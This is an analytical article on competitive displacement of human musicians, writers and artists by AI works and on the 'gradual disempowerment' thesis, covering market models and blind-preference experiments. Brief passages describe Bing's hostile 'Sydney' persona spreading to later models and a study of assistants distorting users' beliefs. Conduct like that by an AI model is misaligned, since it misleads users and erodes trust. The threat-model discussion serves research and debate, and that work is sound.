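# Competitive displacement of human creators by AI and human influence over culture

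## How humans could lose influence over culture without any AI misbehaving

Competitive displacement of human creators is the loss of audience or income that musicians, illustrators, writers and other makers suffer when AI works are cheaper, more plentiful or preferred. A generative model can turn a short written prompt into a finished song, picture or story, which the user can then offer on the same streaming services, image libraries and online bookshops that human creators depend on. Much of the public argument concerns livelihoods and copyright. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm, also worry that people in general might lose their influence over shared tastes, beliefs and values through ordinary buying and selling, even if every AI system does what its users ask.

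*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) sets out the argument at length. A version for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position* (2025), followed in July. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a takeover. "Culture" here covers beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. In the paper, a "misaligned" culture is one that no longer gives people much of what they want. The term does not refer to a faulty AI model.

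### Why culture has needed people

The argument starts from the theory of cultural evolution, which treats ideas, habits, recipes and tunes as variants that compete for people to hold them and pass them on. Until now every variant has needed human hosts. Kulveit and colleagues argue that variants that help their hosts, such as a craft technique or a way of settling disputes, therefore tend to spread because the people who hold them do well. Variants that harm their hosts can spread only so far, because a community they ruin loses out to other communities and the variants disappear with it. A creed that forbade eating, for example, would die out with its followers. Many harmful variants still survive, usually because they offer people something in return. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the protection is far from perfect and prevents only the extreme case, in which a culture destroys its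 people and continues without them.

People also steer culture, both explicitly and implicitly. Explicit steering is deliberate, as when critics attack a book, schools choose what to teach, or moderators remove posts. Implicit steering happens without anyone intending it, as when a songwriter writes about her divorce and listeners recognise the experience. Thousands of such choices keep songs close to human life. Kulveit and his co-authors think people easily overlook implicit steering "because we have never seen its absence". That is a fair point, but it also weakens their case. People made the culture of every past society, so there is no historical comparison to show how much the human makers were contributing.

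Competitive displacement acts on implicit steering first. Critics and teachers can go on exactly as before while the songwriters leave.

### What AI could take over

The printing press and the video camera changed how people made and spread culture, but people still had to come up with what to print or film. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is the first technology that could replace human thinking in every role that culture requires: making works, spreading them, choosing among them and eventually consuming them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a similar list (generation, transmission and selection) but adds that people also choose among AI systems, so human preferences shape how those systems behave.

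Kulveit and his co-authors expect that once AI makes and chooses works, a cultural variant's success will depend partly on how easily models can process and reproduce it. Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The case shows a pattern passing from model to model through public text. But people spread that text, and they did so because the chatbot was behaving badly, so Sydney is weak evidence that culture can spread between models without human hosts or AI misbehaviour.

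Kulveit and his co-authors see speed as a separate danger. Even if human taste still decided what succeeds, models could produce and test variants much faster than people can, and could find the ones that exploit human weaknesses before societies learn to resist them. The pace of these changes is hard to forecast. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes AI as both a mirror of culture and an engine of it, and argues that predictions about culture get worse as the measuring tools improve, because the same technology now also acts on the culture it measures. Anyone who extrapolates from present trends has this problem, including Kulveit and his co-authors.

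### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, human-made culture survives and may even thrive, but humans have less influence over culture as a whole. Human creators keep niche audiences or direct productions that AI carries out, while AI makes most entertainment and teaching material and selects what each person sees. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Modern tools have let Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work, share cultural knowledge more widely and build stronger ties between tribes, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. The comparison fits the outcome but is a poor guide to how it would come about, because settler governments took land and suppressed languages by force, whereas AI could displace human creators simply because customers choose what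 it makes.

In absolute disempowerment, humans no longer shape culture or benefit from it. Works might become incomprehensible to people, or AI systems might sustain ideologies hostile to humans without any human believers. As long as humans are the audience, a cultural variant depends on them for attention and money, which limits how much it can harm them. That limit disappears only if machines take over consumption too. Evidence from the markets for songs, pictures and books therefore bears almost entirely on relative disempowerment.

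*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence and any realistic means of ever regaining it. Influence here means the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern what AI does. Losing market share does not by itself meet either condition. By this standard, if AI wrote nine in ten songs in a country, the people there would not be permanently disempowered as long as they could still change the rules and bring human music back.

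### Ordinary incentives are enough

None of this requires a deceptive or power-seeking model. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the drift to "individuals and institutions following their local incentives" and point out that it can continue while each AI system meets its specification.

In a hypothetical example, a café owner who needs four hours of quiet background music picks the cheapest playlist. Someone with a subscription to a music generator uploads two hundred tracks, since each costs almost nothing to make and any of them might earn a little. To retain listeners, the streaming service recommends whatever keeps them playing music. A session guitarist gets fewer calls and takes another job. Nobody wanted people to lose influence over music, and the generator did what its user asked.

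Other pressures work in the same direction. AI can give people more patience and affection than most get from one another. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who avoid it miss out on more social contact. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on lobbying and persuasion, which is the main reason Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that politics would correct the market in time.

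### From cheap songs to shared values

The market version of the argument has six links.

1. AI makes new works so cheap that their number rises steeply.
2. Audiences accept the AI works, knowingly or because they cannot tell the difference.
3. Money that would have gone to human creators goes to AI works.
4. Recommendation systems, the software that picks what to show each user, give AI works reach, or at least do not hold them back.
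5. Human creators earn less or reach fewer people, and some of them quit or never start.
6. With fewer human makers, people in general have less influence over the values that culture carries.

Some links matter more than others. Almost nothing happens without a cheap supply of AI work and an audience that accepts it. Pay and recommendation can speed the process up or nearly stop it, depending on rules that platforms largely write for themselves. Whether creators leave is a question about careers, which economists know how to study. The link to values is different because it concerns who shapes what people want rather than who sells works, and sales figures can't establish that. Evidence for the first five links would establish competitive displacement, but establishing gradual disempowerment also requires evidence for the sixth.

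Displacement also creates a feedback loop, because each creator who leaves raises the AI share of the next year's works, and those works can become training data for later models.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes three kinds of displacement by what people stop doing. In production displacement, AI works are cheaper and more personalised than human works, and they take the attention that kept human creators in business. In selection displacement, software selects which ideas and styles reach people, who still consume culture but lose their say over what is on offer. In participation displacement, AI companions, tutors and therapists replace the people with whom users would otherwise form and test their values.

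Cheap supply, creators' pay and creators' exit are all part of production, and recommendation is part of selection. Participation, which Sahoo considers the most profound of the three, happens mostly outside the market for creative works. A teenager who listens only to human bands can still form her opinions by talking with a chatbot, and music charts and royalty statements would not show this.

### Four shares that can move apart

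Displacement can be measured in at least four ways that should be kept separate, though claims about how far it has gone often rest on a single number. The human share of works made is the fraction of all works released in a period that were made by humans. The human share of attention weights each work by the time people spend on it, and the human share of income weights each work by the money it earns. The human share of decisions about what spreads is the fraction of plays or showings in which a person rather than software picked the work.

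Suppose a streaming service receives 1,000 new songs in a month and 600 of them are fully AI-generated, meaning a model produced them from a prompt with little further human work. The human share of works made is 40%. If the 600 songs draw 2% of the listening to that month's releases, the human share of attention is 98%. If the service pays per play but withholds royalties from half of the AI plays, the human share of income rises to about 99%. If software picks 70% of what people hear, the human share of decisions is 30%, whether or not any of the songs are AI-generated.

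AI's share of the works made is easy to confuse with its share of people's attention. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the proportion of widely consumed content that humans primarily create, which combines the two measures. Sahoo proposes a "Production Index", equal to one minus AI's average share of attention across fields of culture, with each field weighted by its importance to the community. Suppose music has a weight of 0.6 and AI takes 5% of listening, while books have a weight of 0.4 and AI takes 10% of reading. The index is then 1 − (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 0.93. Despite its name, the index measures attention, so adding ten million AI songs that nobody played would leave it at 0.93.

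Sahoo's "Selection Index" comes closer to measuring the share of decisions. It is the proportion of curation decisions in each channel that have meaningful human oversight, weighted by each channel's reach. Oversight counts as meaningful only if a person has the authority to overrule the software and a record of doing so often enough. Two more indices cover participation and the diversity of AI output, and Sahoo bases several policy proposals on the set. None of the four indices tracks income, although lost income would be a large part of why creators leave.

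Income is also the hardest share to define, because people collect the royalties on AI works too. The useful figure for measuring displacement is the part that goes to the makers of human works. Whoever measures the shares has to count works made partly with AI as either human or AI works, and every share except the last depends on that choice.

### AI, or people using AI

Most AI works are still uploaded by a person who wrote the prompt or at least chose to publish the result. A songwriter who loses an audience to these works is therefore usually losing it to another person with different tools. How much that person contributes varies widely. A musician may decide what a song is about, write the words and melody, and let a model supply the drums, which makes the song an AI-assisted work. Someone else may type a request for calm piano music and upload whatever comes out, or run a script that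 does so a thousand times overnight and never listen to any of it. All of these people collect royalties, including the owner of the script, who has decided almost nothing about the music.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI acting alone. If the work of these teams systematically departs from the values of people working unaided, but the teams win because they are faster or more capable, culture could drift even though humans are still involved in all the work. The paper argues that this could happen but does not measure it. Its data are 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, searched for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe form, a potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation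 in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which are very different from commercial songwriting.

They also argue that losing a skill is not in itself disempowering, a distinction that applies well to creative work. A navigator who can no longer steer by the stars but has GPS still gets where she wants to go. Similarly, a composer who has forgotten how to mix a track has lost little, as long as the music still expresses what she cares about.

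Most creators can lose their influence when people who use AI displace them. If fifty uploaders with good software replace ten thousand songwriters, humans as a group may collect the same royalties as before, but 9,950 fewer of them will influence what gets sung.

### If no AI misbehaves, who loses?

That last possibility is close to the most serious general objection to gradual disempowerment, which Tom Davidson makes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that every convincing version of the story involves a more familiar problem: either the AI systems are misaligned after all, or some humans end up with the power that others lost. If AI does what its owners want, its earnings go to those owners, who are people. The heads of a few governments and companies, with truthful AI advisers, would foresee their own loss of power and have strong reason to prevent it. Davidson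 guesses that a world where alignment is solved and all humans still lose power is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He presents the post as rough notes, and he allows for a distinct danger from AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power.

Davidson adds that people with money would still decide which culture to pay for. Acerbi and de Courson (2025) give this some support in *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture*. In three of the four cases they modelled, even weak preferences determined where culture settled.

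In the discussion under Davidson's post, Jan Kulveit replied that his agreement depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he grants Davidson's point. If it means that AI does what its developer wants and approves, he thinks the danger remains, because institutions have their own interests and their AI will serve those. Another participant argued that humans already produce clickbait for profit and will own shares in the companies whose AI competes to produce more of it. Kulveit also doubted that formal ownership guarantees control, noting that Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name although the king has very little say over it. A commenter objected that English kings lost their power through rebellion and, in one case, beheading. The objection is historically correct, and it makes the example a poor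 model of gradual, peaceful loss of control.

The two sides disagree less about culture than they first appear to. Davidson accepts that markets and cultural change could take influence away from most people and leave it with a few owners, even if nobody set out to seize power. His objection counts against the claim that all humans would lose influence, and it is strong in a market where humans upload the AI works and own shares in the companies involved. It doesn't show that songwriters or listeners who own no part of a platform would keep their influence.

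Davidson also expects a gradual problem to leave time for a response. Sahoo argues the opposite about culture. People notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop counting, but culture forms the preferences by which they judge it, so a harmful drift may feel to them like a change in what they want. This is plausible and very hard to test. Sahoo also makes it part of the definition of "memetic capture", which applies only where humans can no longer recognise the displacement. The argument fits some links of the chain much better than others. A slow change in values could well pass unnoticed, but a session musician with no bookings notices at once, and is likely to complain to platforms and politicians long before anyone's values have shifted.

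In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and his co-authors overlook this kind of resistance. They rely, in Jedlička's view, only on feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that slows things down, such as organised opposition, open conflict and changes in how the public understands the technology. This criticism is slightly overstated, because Kulveit and his co-authors do discuss resistance and warn that any rule that sacrifices profit gives firms a reason to get round it. But they never estimate how strong the opposition might be compared with the pressure to adopt AI, which makes their confidence about the direction of change hard to justify.

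## Why a few works take most of the audience, and what cheap AI supply changes

Music, film and publishing are winner-take-all markets, meaning that a few works or people take most of the audience and income. Whether AI songs displace human musicians therefore depends on how many become hits. Twenty AI songs in a year's top hundred would cost human musicians a good deal of income, far more than a million AI songs that nobody plays. How easily AI works could become hits depends on what makes a hit, and economists disagree about that.

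### One performance can serve everyone

The economist Sherwin Rosen gave the standard answer in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981). He wanted to explain why leading performers earn far more than those just below them, even though most of the audience can barely tell them apart, a puzzle described in the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars*. Rosen argued that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, since hearing three mediocre singers is not as good as hearing one great one, and that one performance can serve a huge audience at almost no extra cost. A soprano in 1850 could fill only one theatre a night, so her rivals could sing in the next town. With recordings, everyone can hear the best soprano for about the same price as any other, so a slightly more talented singer can earn far more than her rivals.

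But a big audience doesn't necessarily bring a big income. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, describes an objection by Lex Borghans and Loek Groot. Suppose two listeners would each pay $2 for a song by the better of two artists and $1 for a song by the weaker one. If each artist can serve only one listener, the better artist earns $2. If songs cost nothing to copy, the better artist could serve both listeners, but if she charges more than $1, the weaker artist can undercut her and take them both. So she charges $1, sells two copies and earns $2, the same as before.

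In this example, a nearly free AI song would be the weaker artist's work and would limit what a star could charge. But most people now pay a flat monthly fee for music, so a cheap song saves the listener nothing. On a streaming service, low production costs matter mainly because they increase the number of songs people upload.

### Stars among equals

Moshe Adler's 1985 theory explains how a few artists can draw most of the audience without being more talented than the rest. Adler observes that with art "the more you know, the more you enjoy". Listeners build up this knowledge, which economists call consumption capital, by listening to an artist, talking with friends and reading about the artist. It is much easier to find people to talk to and things to read if the artist is already popular, so people gain by choosing what others have chosen.

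Stars can then arise by luck. Listeners try new artists more or less at random, one artist happens to gain a few more listeners than the others, and that small lead attracts more people. Some artists try to create this lead themselves, for instance by paying disc jockeys or buying copies of their own books to get onto the bestseller list. Once a star is established, an equally talented rival cannot win the audience over even at a lower price, because listeners would still lack friends who know the rival's songs. Fans also tend to underrate the rival, because they compare an artist they have followed for years with one they have heard once.

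Adler's theory implies that famous musicians have some protection from AI, even AI that is just as good as they are. Someone who uploads two hundred tracks under forty invented names gives listeners nothing to follow or discuss. An unknown human songwriter lacks that protection too, and competes with all the AI tracks for the few listeners willing to try something new. An AI persona with enough fans would have the same advantage as a famous musician.

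### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

Sales records can't show how much of a star's success was luck, because they cover only one course of events. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) compared several histories of the same artificial music market. Visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. The two experiments had 14,341 participants, mostly American teenagers and young adults.

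About a fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. Their downloads show how much each song appealed to people who could not see anyone else's choices. The website randomly sent everyone else to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads. The songs appeared in random order on a grid in one experiment, and in a single column with the most downloaded at the top in the other.

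The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports coefficients from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds when the songs were in random order. When the songs were in order of popularity, the coefficients ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, compared with 0.19 for visitors who saw no counts. The order of the list strongly affected which songs people tried. A visitor had about a 20% chance of playing the most popular song when the order was random and almost a 50% chance when that song was at the top. Recommendation software also determines what people see first,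 so it could plausibly have a similar effect.

Success also became harder to predict, with the same song doing well in one world and badly in another. Ranking the songs by popularity made success about 50% more unpredictable, although the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Quality still mattered somewhat, since the songs people liked best without seeing any counts rarely did badly and the least liked rarely did well. But Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible.

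A third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international visitors, produced similar inequality but different winners. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the second experiment's eight worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the third experiment's two worlds. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later study with 12,207 participants, showed people the songs' true popularity in reverse order. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, though not for the market as a whole.

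These were free songs on a small website, and the typical visitor played only one. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising, reviews and friends add to it. If they are right, and many hits are good songs that had early luck, AI producers could get hits by releasing a large number of songs that are good enough to have a chance, even if none is better than the best human works.

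### How many AI works match one human work?

A calculation shows how far quantity can make up for quality. Suppose each work's quality is a single number, and human works' scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. About one human work in 44 then scores above 2, one in 740 above 3 and one in 31,600 above 4. Suppose also that fully AI-generated works have a mean of −1 and the same spread, so the typical AI work is worse than about five in six human works.

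An AI work above 3 has to lie four standard deviations above the AI average, which happens once in 31,600 works. It therefore takes 31,600 / 740, or about 43, AI works per human work to produce the same number above 3. In general, if AI works have mean m and standard deviation s, the number needed at a threshold t is

P(Z > t) / P(Z > (t − m)/s),

where Z is a standard normal variable. The results depend heavily on both m and s.

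| AI mean | AI spread | AI works per human work, above 2 | Above 3 | Above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 17 | 43 | 110 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 23 million | 2 trillion | 4 quintillion |
| −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

If AI and human works differ only in average quality, AI can make up the difference with volume, but it needs more volume to do so at higher levels of quality. Halving the gap in average quality cuts the AI volume needed to match the number of human works above 4 from 110 times the human volume to about 9 times, which has the same effect at that level as a twelvefold increase in volume. Once the averages are equal, whoever makes 90% of the works makes 90% of the best ones. Better models therefore help AI most at the top of the market, where human works look safest, and the change could come quickly.

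Spread matters even more. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, puts the number of AI tracks that reach the streaming service Deezer at 75,000 a day. With a mean of −1 and a spread of 1, two or three of each day's tracks would be above 3. Models that produce reliably decent but very similar songs might have a spread of only 0.5, and Deezer would then receive a track above 3 about once every 59 million years. If the AI spread were 1.5, AI works above 3 would outnumber human ones almost three to one at equal volume, even though AI works would be worse on average. So a model that often fails badly but occasionally produces something remarkable is a greater threat to human hits than one that is always competent.

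The relevant threshold depends on how works become hits. It is high if Rosen is right that listeners go to the very best, and lower if Adler is right that a work only has to be good enough to catch on and success then depends on luck. At a threshold of 1, seven AI works match one human work.

The calculation leaves out the labour of finding the good works. Someone who gave every track thirty seconds would need about 263 hours to find an AI track above 3, compared with about six hours for a human one. Uploaders can do some of this searching. If they generate ten songs each time and upload only the best, the number of AI uploads needed per human work to produce as many works above 3 falls from 43 to about 4, provided they can tell which song is best. The calculation also treats every AI work as an independent draw, but a thousand songs from one model may be so alike that they compete for the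 same listeners.

### A market with a gap in the middle

Several recent economic models cover the effects on prices and careers. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, describe a market where consumers differ in how much they care about quality. A consumer with taste θ gets a net benefit of θq − p − Φ from a work of quality q and price p, where Φ is the nuisance of searching through AI material and grows with the amount of it. More skilled people can make better work, but their costs rise with the square of its quality. In the model, AI works cost 5% as much as human ones and can reach at most 65% of human quality.

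The least skilled creators then leave the market, those with middling skill switch to AI, and the most skilled go on making their own work. Nobody makes human work that is only slightly better than the best AI work, because it would cost far more to make and sell for only a little more. Zhang and Zhang call the resulting gap in quality a "middle-class hollow".

In the paper's numerical example, 14.4% of consumers bought a human work before AI arrived, at a price of 2.32. Afterwards, 12.8% bought one at 2.00, and another 35.4% bought an AI work at 1.10. Human creators' revenue fell by about 23%, and most AI customers had previously bought nothing. This displacement is much milder than the talk of a hollow suggests. The paper also reports a 72% fall in the average price, which cannot be right, because even the AI price is only about 53% below 2.32.

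In a bleaker simulation with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers, incomes collapse faster than people can learn new skills, and the number of active human creators drops almost to zero before a few recover. In the end, nine of the original 50 creators (18%) survive by giving up technical skill for creative skill.

Both results depend heavily on the set-up. Zhang and Zhang chose some of the parameters with an automated search that rewarded settings in which some humans survived, so the 18% is not a forecast. They also assumed that AI improves several times more slowly at creative tasks than at technical ones, which makes creativity the only safe area for humans.

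Two years earlier, Yukun Zhang published a simpler model in *The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms* (Zhang, 2024). It assumes that AI can supply unlimited content as soon as the price covers its almost negligible cost. Zhang infers that supply must exceed demand and that the market has no equilibrium. This does not follow, because if producers will supply any quantity at a given price, the price settles there and consumers decide how much they want, as in any textbook market with constant costs.

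Zhang also argues that AI strengthens the biggest creators, because users faced with much more content rely on recommendations that favour familiar names, and that it helps niche creators by lowering their costs. Both effects are plausible, but his equations do not show which is larger, so they give little indication of how the middle of the market would fare. The 2026 model does cover the middle, because it caps AI quality and includes creators who differ in skill.

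### The same attention among more producers

*The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (Catovic, 2026) leaves AI quality aside and considers what happens when the number of producers grows but the audience's time does not. The paper is about software, but the reasoning also applies to songs. Let A be the total attention available, B the number of producers and z the pull of everything else people could do. If all products are equally good, each receives A/(B + z). With A = 10,000 and z = 100, each producer gets about 9 units of attention when there are 1,000 producers, and exactly 1 when there are 9,900.

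Producers keep entering as long as they can make a profit. If a product costs k to make and each unit of attention earns p, entry stops when average attention per producer falls to k/p. This level doesn't depend on the size of the audience, because a larger audience would attract more producers until each got the same amount of attention as before. Cheaper production lowers k, so the average producer gets less attention.

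Catovic does not distinguish human producers from AI ones, but the model is easy to extend. Suppose an AI song costs 5% as much as a human one, as in Zhang and Zhang's model. People will keep uploading AI songs until the typical one only just pays for itself, and a human song will then need twenty times as much attention as an AI song to cover its cost. In Catovic's basic formula, attention grows exponentially with quality, so with his standard setting a song needs a quality advantage of ln 20, or about 3, to get twenty times the attention. If every AI song had a quality of −1, human songs would have to be above 2 to break even, and only about one in 44 is. The other 43 would lose money, even though most of them are better than any AI song.

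Some artists keep working even when they lose money. Adler points out that artists also get what economists call psychic income, the satisfaction of practising their art, and that when an artist gives up, this satisfaction is lost rather than passed to a competitor. Many musicians already work for very little, and they may carry on for some time after a purely commercial producer would have left.

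Catovic explains concentration by adding popularity to the model, so that products with more attention attract more of it. In his simulation of 1,000 producers, the top 1% get 4.8% of attention when popularity has no effect and 62.7% when its effect is strong. In the strong case, the typical producer gets about 4% of the average amount of attention. The 4.8% figure seems to be a mistake, because the model's own formula gives about 9% when popularity has no effect. Older work on rich-get-richer processes strongly supports the direction of the result, but the exact percentages deserve little trust.

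Catovic compares the simulation with Apple's US app store, where the top 1% of publishers have about 70% of downloads and nearly a quarter of apps have fewer than 100 downloads. The simulation comes close to both figures, but only after Catovic has picked the strength of the popularity effect that fits best, so the same caution applies.

The total amount of attention may also not be fixed. *Dream machine* argues that it is because listeners have no more waking hours than in 2016, but they can fill more of those hours with music. Zhang and Zhang's model assumes that AI brings in new customers. If AI songs mostly fill silence in cafés and offices, musicians lose less than a model with fixed attention implies.

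### Replaced hits or a lost middle

The models allow two outcomes. In one, AI works take over the top of the market, and human hits become rare. In the other, famous musicians and authors keep their audiences, while AI takes the work that used to support less famous creators, such as background music, stock illustration and routine genre fiction.

Which of these outcomes occurs depends on whether the best AI works can be as good as the best human ones. The human elite survives in Zhang and Zhang's model because the model fixes AI quality at 65% of the human level. In the worked example, a narrow spread in AI quality has the same effect as a cap. Without such a limit, a large enough volume of AI works will eventually include as many excellent works as humans make, and better AI models reduce the volume required.

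AI's reliance on human work for training might also limit how far it displaces human creators. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (2024) models a contest for attention in which AI's strength on each topic depends on how much human creators have produced on it. If people abandoned a topic, AI would become weaker there too, and some creators could return. That may hold for new styles and current events, but it is less convincing for love songs, because a model already trained on decades of them does not get worse when songwriters stop.

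Recent evidence counts against a fixed ceiling, at least for simple products. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared small computer games that people designed by instructing an AI coding agent with games that an AI designed alone. Players offered an average of $0.47 to play an AI's game and $0.37 to play an amateur's. Games by creative professionals also did worse than the AI's.

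The AI games were ahead at every decile above the lowest, though not all of these differences were statistically significant. No group of outstanding human designers appeared, although Conlon and Schwardmann had thought that hundreds of different people might produce more varied games, and so better top games, than one model answering the same prompt repeatedly.

The experiment is weaker evidence about hits, because its top decile is the best tenth of games, whereas a hit song may be one in many thousands. Players also tried each game for only about a minute and could not see what other people had chosen, so nobody could become a star in Adler's sense. Conlon and Schwardmann are unsure whether the result extends to superstar markets such as music or books. There is some direct evidence for books. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that books with substantial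 AI text reduce the revenue of individual books and compete for top ranks that books without AI text used to hold. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will stay in the lower part of the market.

If there is no ceiling, human stars have to rely on fame. Adler's argument implies that fame will protect them as long as listeners want an artist their friends also know and do not become attached to AI performers in the same way. A singer with twenty million fans can keep them against rivals of equal quality, but a newcomer with a first single has no such advantage over the day's 75,000 AI tracks. Human artists could therefore seem secure at the top of the market for years after new ones had stopped reaching it.

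## Whether audiences accept AI works in place of human ones

Fame can protect human artists only as long as audiences care who made a work. People might accept AI works because they cannot tell them from human ones, because they like them at least as much, or because they know AI made them and do not mind. Accurate labels would send some listeners back to human musicians if those listeners mind AI music but cannot recognize it, but would have very little effect on listeners who already know and do not mind.

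### Can people tell?

The best-known test is a survey that the polling firm Ipsos ran for the streaming service Deezer. Deezer (2025) reported that 97% of 9,000 adults in eight countries failed to tell AI music from human music. Each person heard three tracks, two by AI and one by people. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

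The journalist Terrence O'Brien points out in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that respondents had to classify all three tracks correctly to pass. Random guessing would give a pass rate of 12.5%, but only 3% of respondents passed, so these clips probably misled listeners in a consistent way. O'Brien played them to ten people, who got 43% of the individual answers right. Several of them found one track so obviously artificial that they suspected a trick and guessed that it was real. The survey is good evidence that some AI tracks can pass for human ones, but three clips are far too few to show how often AI music does so.

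*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) used more varied music. The researchers paired songs by independent human artists with songs that people had made using the AI generator Suno and posted online. They did not tell listeners that every test pair contained exactly one of each. When listeners picked one song as the AI one, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which is no better than chance. They did better when the two songs sounded alike (66%), and better still when those similar songs had lyrics (75%), perhaps because a close comparison makes odd singing easier to notice. Listeners also did better if they had long experience playing an instrument or knew something about AI music.

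Those percentages exclude the 43% of answers in which listeners thought that both songs or neither came from AI, or could not decide. Only about a third of all answers were correct. The AI songs date from 2023 to early 2025, so current ones are probably harder to spot. *Melody or Machine (2025)* describes another blind test, in which listeners judged the songs of some AI models more realistic than human recordings.

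People are slightly better with pictures. In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers which ones a human had made. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of all 11,123 participants and found a median score of 60%.

Respondents also named a favourite picture, and they were more likely than others to think a human had made it. They judged their favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The association was positive for all 50 pictures and about as strong for AI works as for human ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy a picture more if they think a person made it, or may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person did. Respondents named their favourites last, so some may also have chosen only among pictures they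 had already judged human-made.

That last possibility can't explain a similar result for poems. In a 2024 experiment by Porter and Machery, which Chen and colleagues reanalysed, 230 people rated each poem before guessing who had written it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a human had written it, whether or not they were right.

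So people are least likely to suspect the AI works they like most, and disliking AI art in general does little to change this. Respondents with the most negative opinion of AI art still chose an AI picture as their favourite 47% of the time, compared with 60% for those with the most positive opinion. In every opinion group, at least a third of respondents chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed a human had made it.

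### Do people like AI works when they don't know?

Porter and Machery's readers rated the AI poems higher than the human ones, which included work by famous poets. The result was striking at the time, but the study used only ten short poems. Later experiments compared AI with trained writers on longer passages.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared excerpts by three AI models with excerpts by 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. Each excerpt was up to 450 words long and in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers judged the human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work.

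When the models had only instructions and examples, the writers strongly preferred the human excerpts for quality, with an odds ratio of 0.13 (values above 1 favour AI), while the ratio for general readers was 1.82. After the researchers further trained (fine-tuned) ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, both groups preferred the AI excerpts. The odds ratios for quality rose to 1.87 for the writers and 5.42 for general readers. These correspond to choosing the AI excerpt in 58% and 70% of comparisons, respectively, so the preference is smaller than the ratios make it look.

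Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them they had preferred AI text. Some found this upsetting, and many no longer trusted their own judgement of good writing. Some began to value the process and intention behind writing more than the quality of the finished text. General readers had mostly judged the excerpts on flow and clarity, while the writers had paid more attention to voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives.

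The experiment favoured AI in one respect, because the human writers had to imitate someone else's style and might have done better in their own. A 450-word excerpt also does not need a plot, and general readers hardly agreed with one another about which excerpts were better. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of tuning a model and generating 100,000 words at $81 per author, about 0.3% of what their writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. The $81 excludes the human work of turning raw text into a novel, which could be most of the job.

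Blind tests of music have had similar results. For *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) collected 15,000 comparisons from 2,500 people for songs by 12 AI models. According to Figueiredo and colleagues, participants generally preferred the AI songs to those by independent artists. In *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) found that listeners were also more likely to want to hear AI songs again than human ones.

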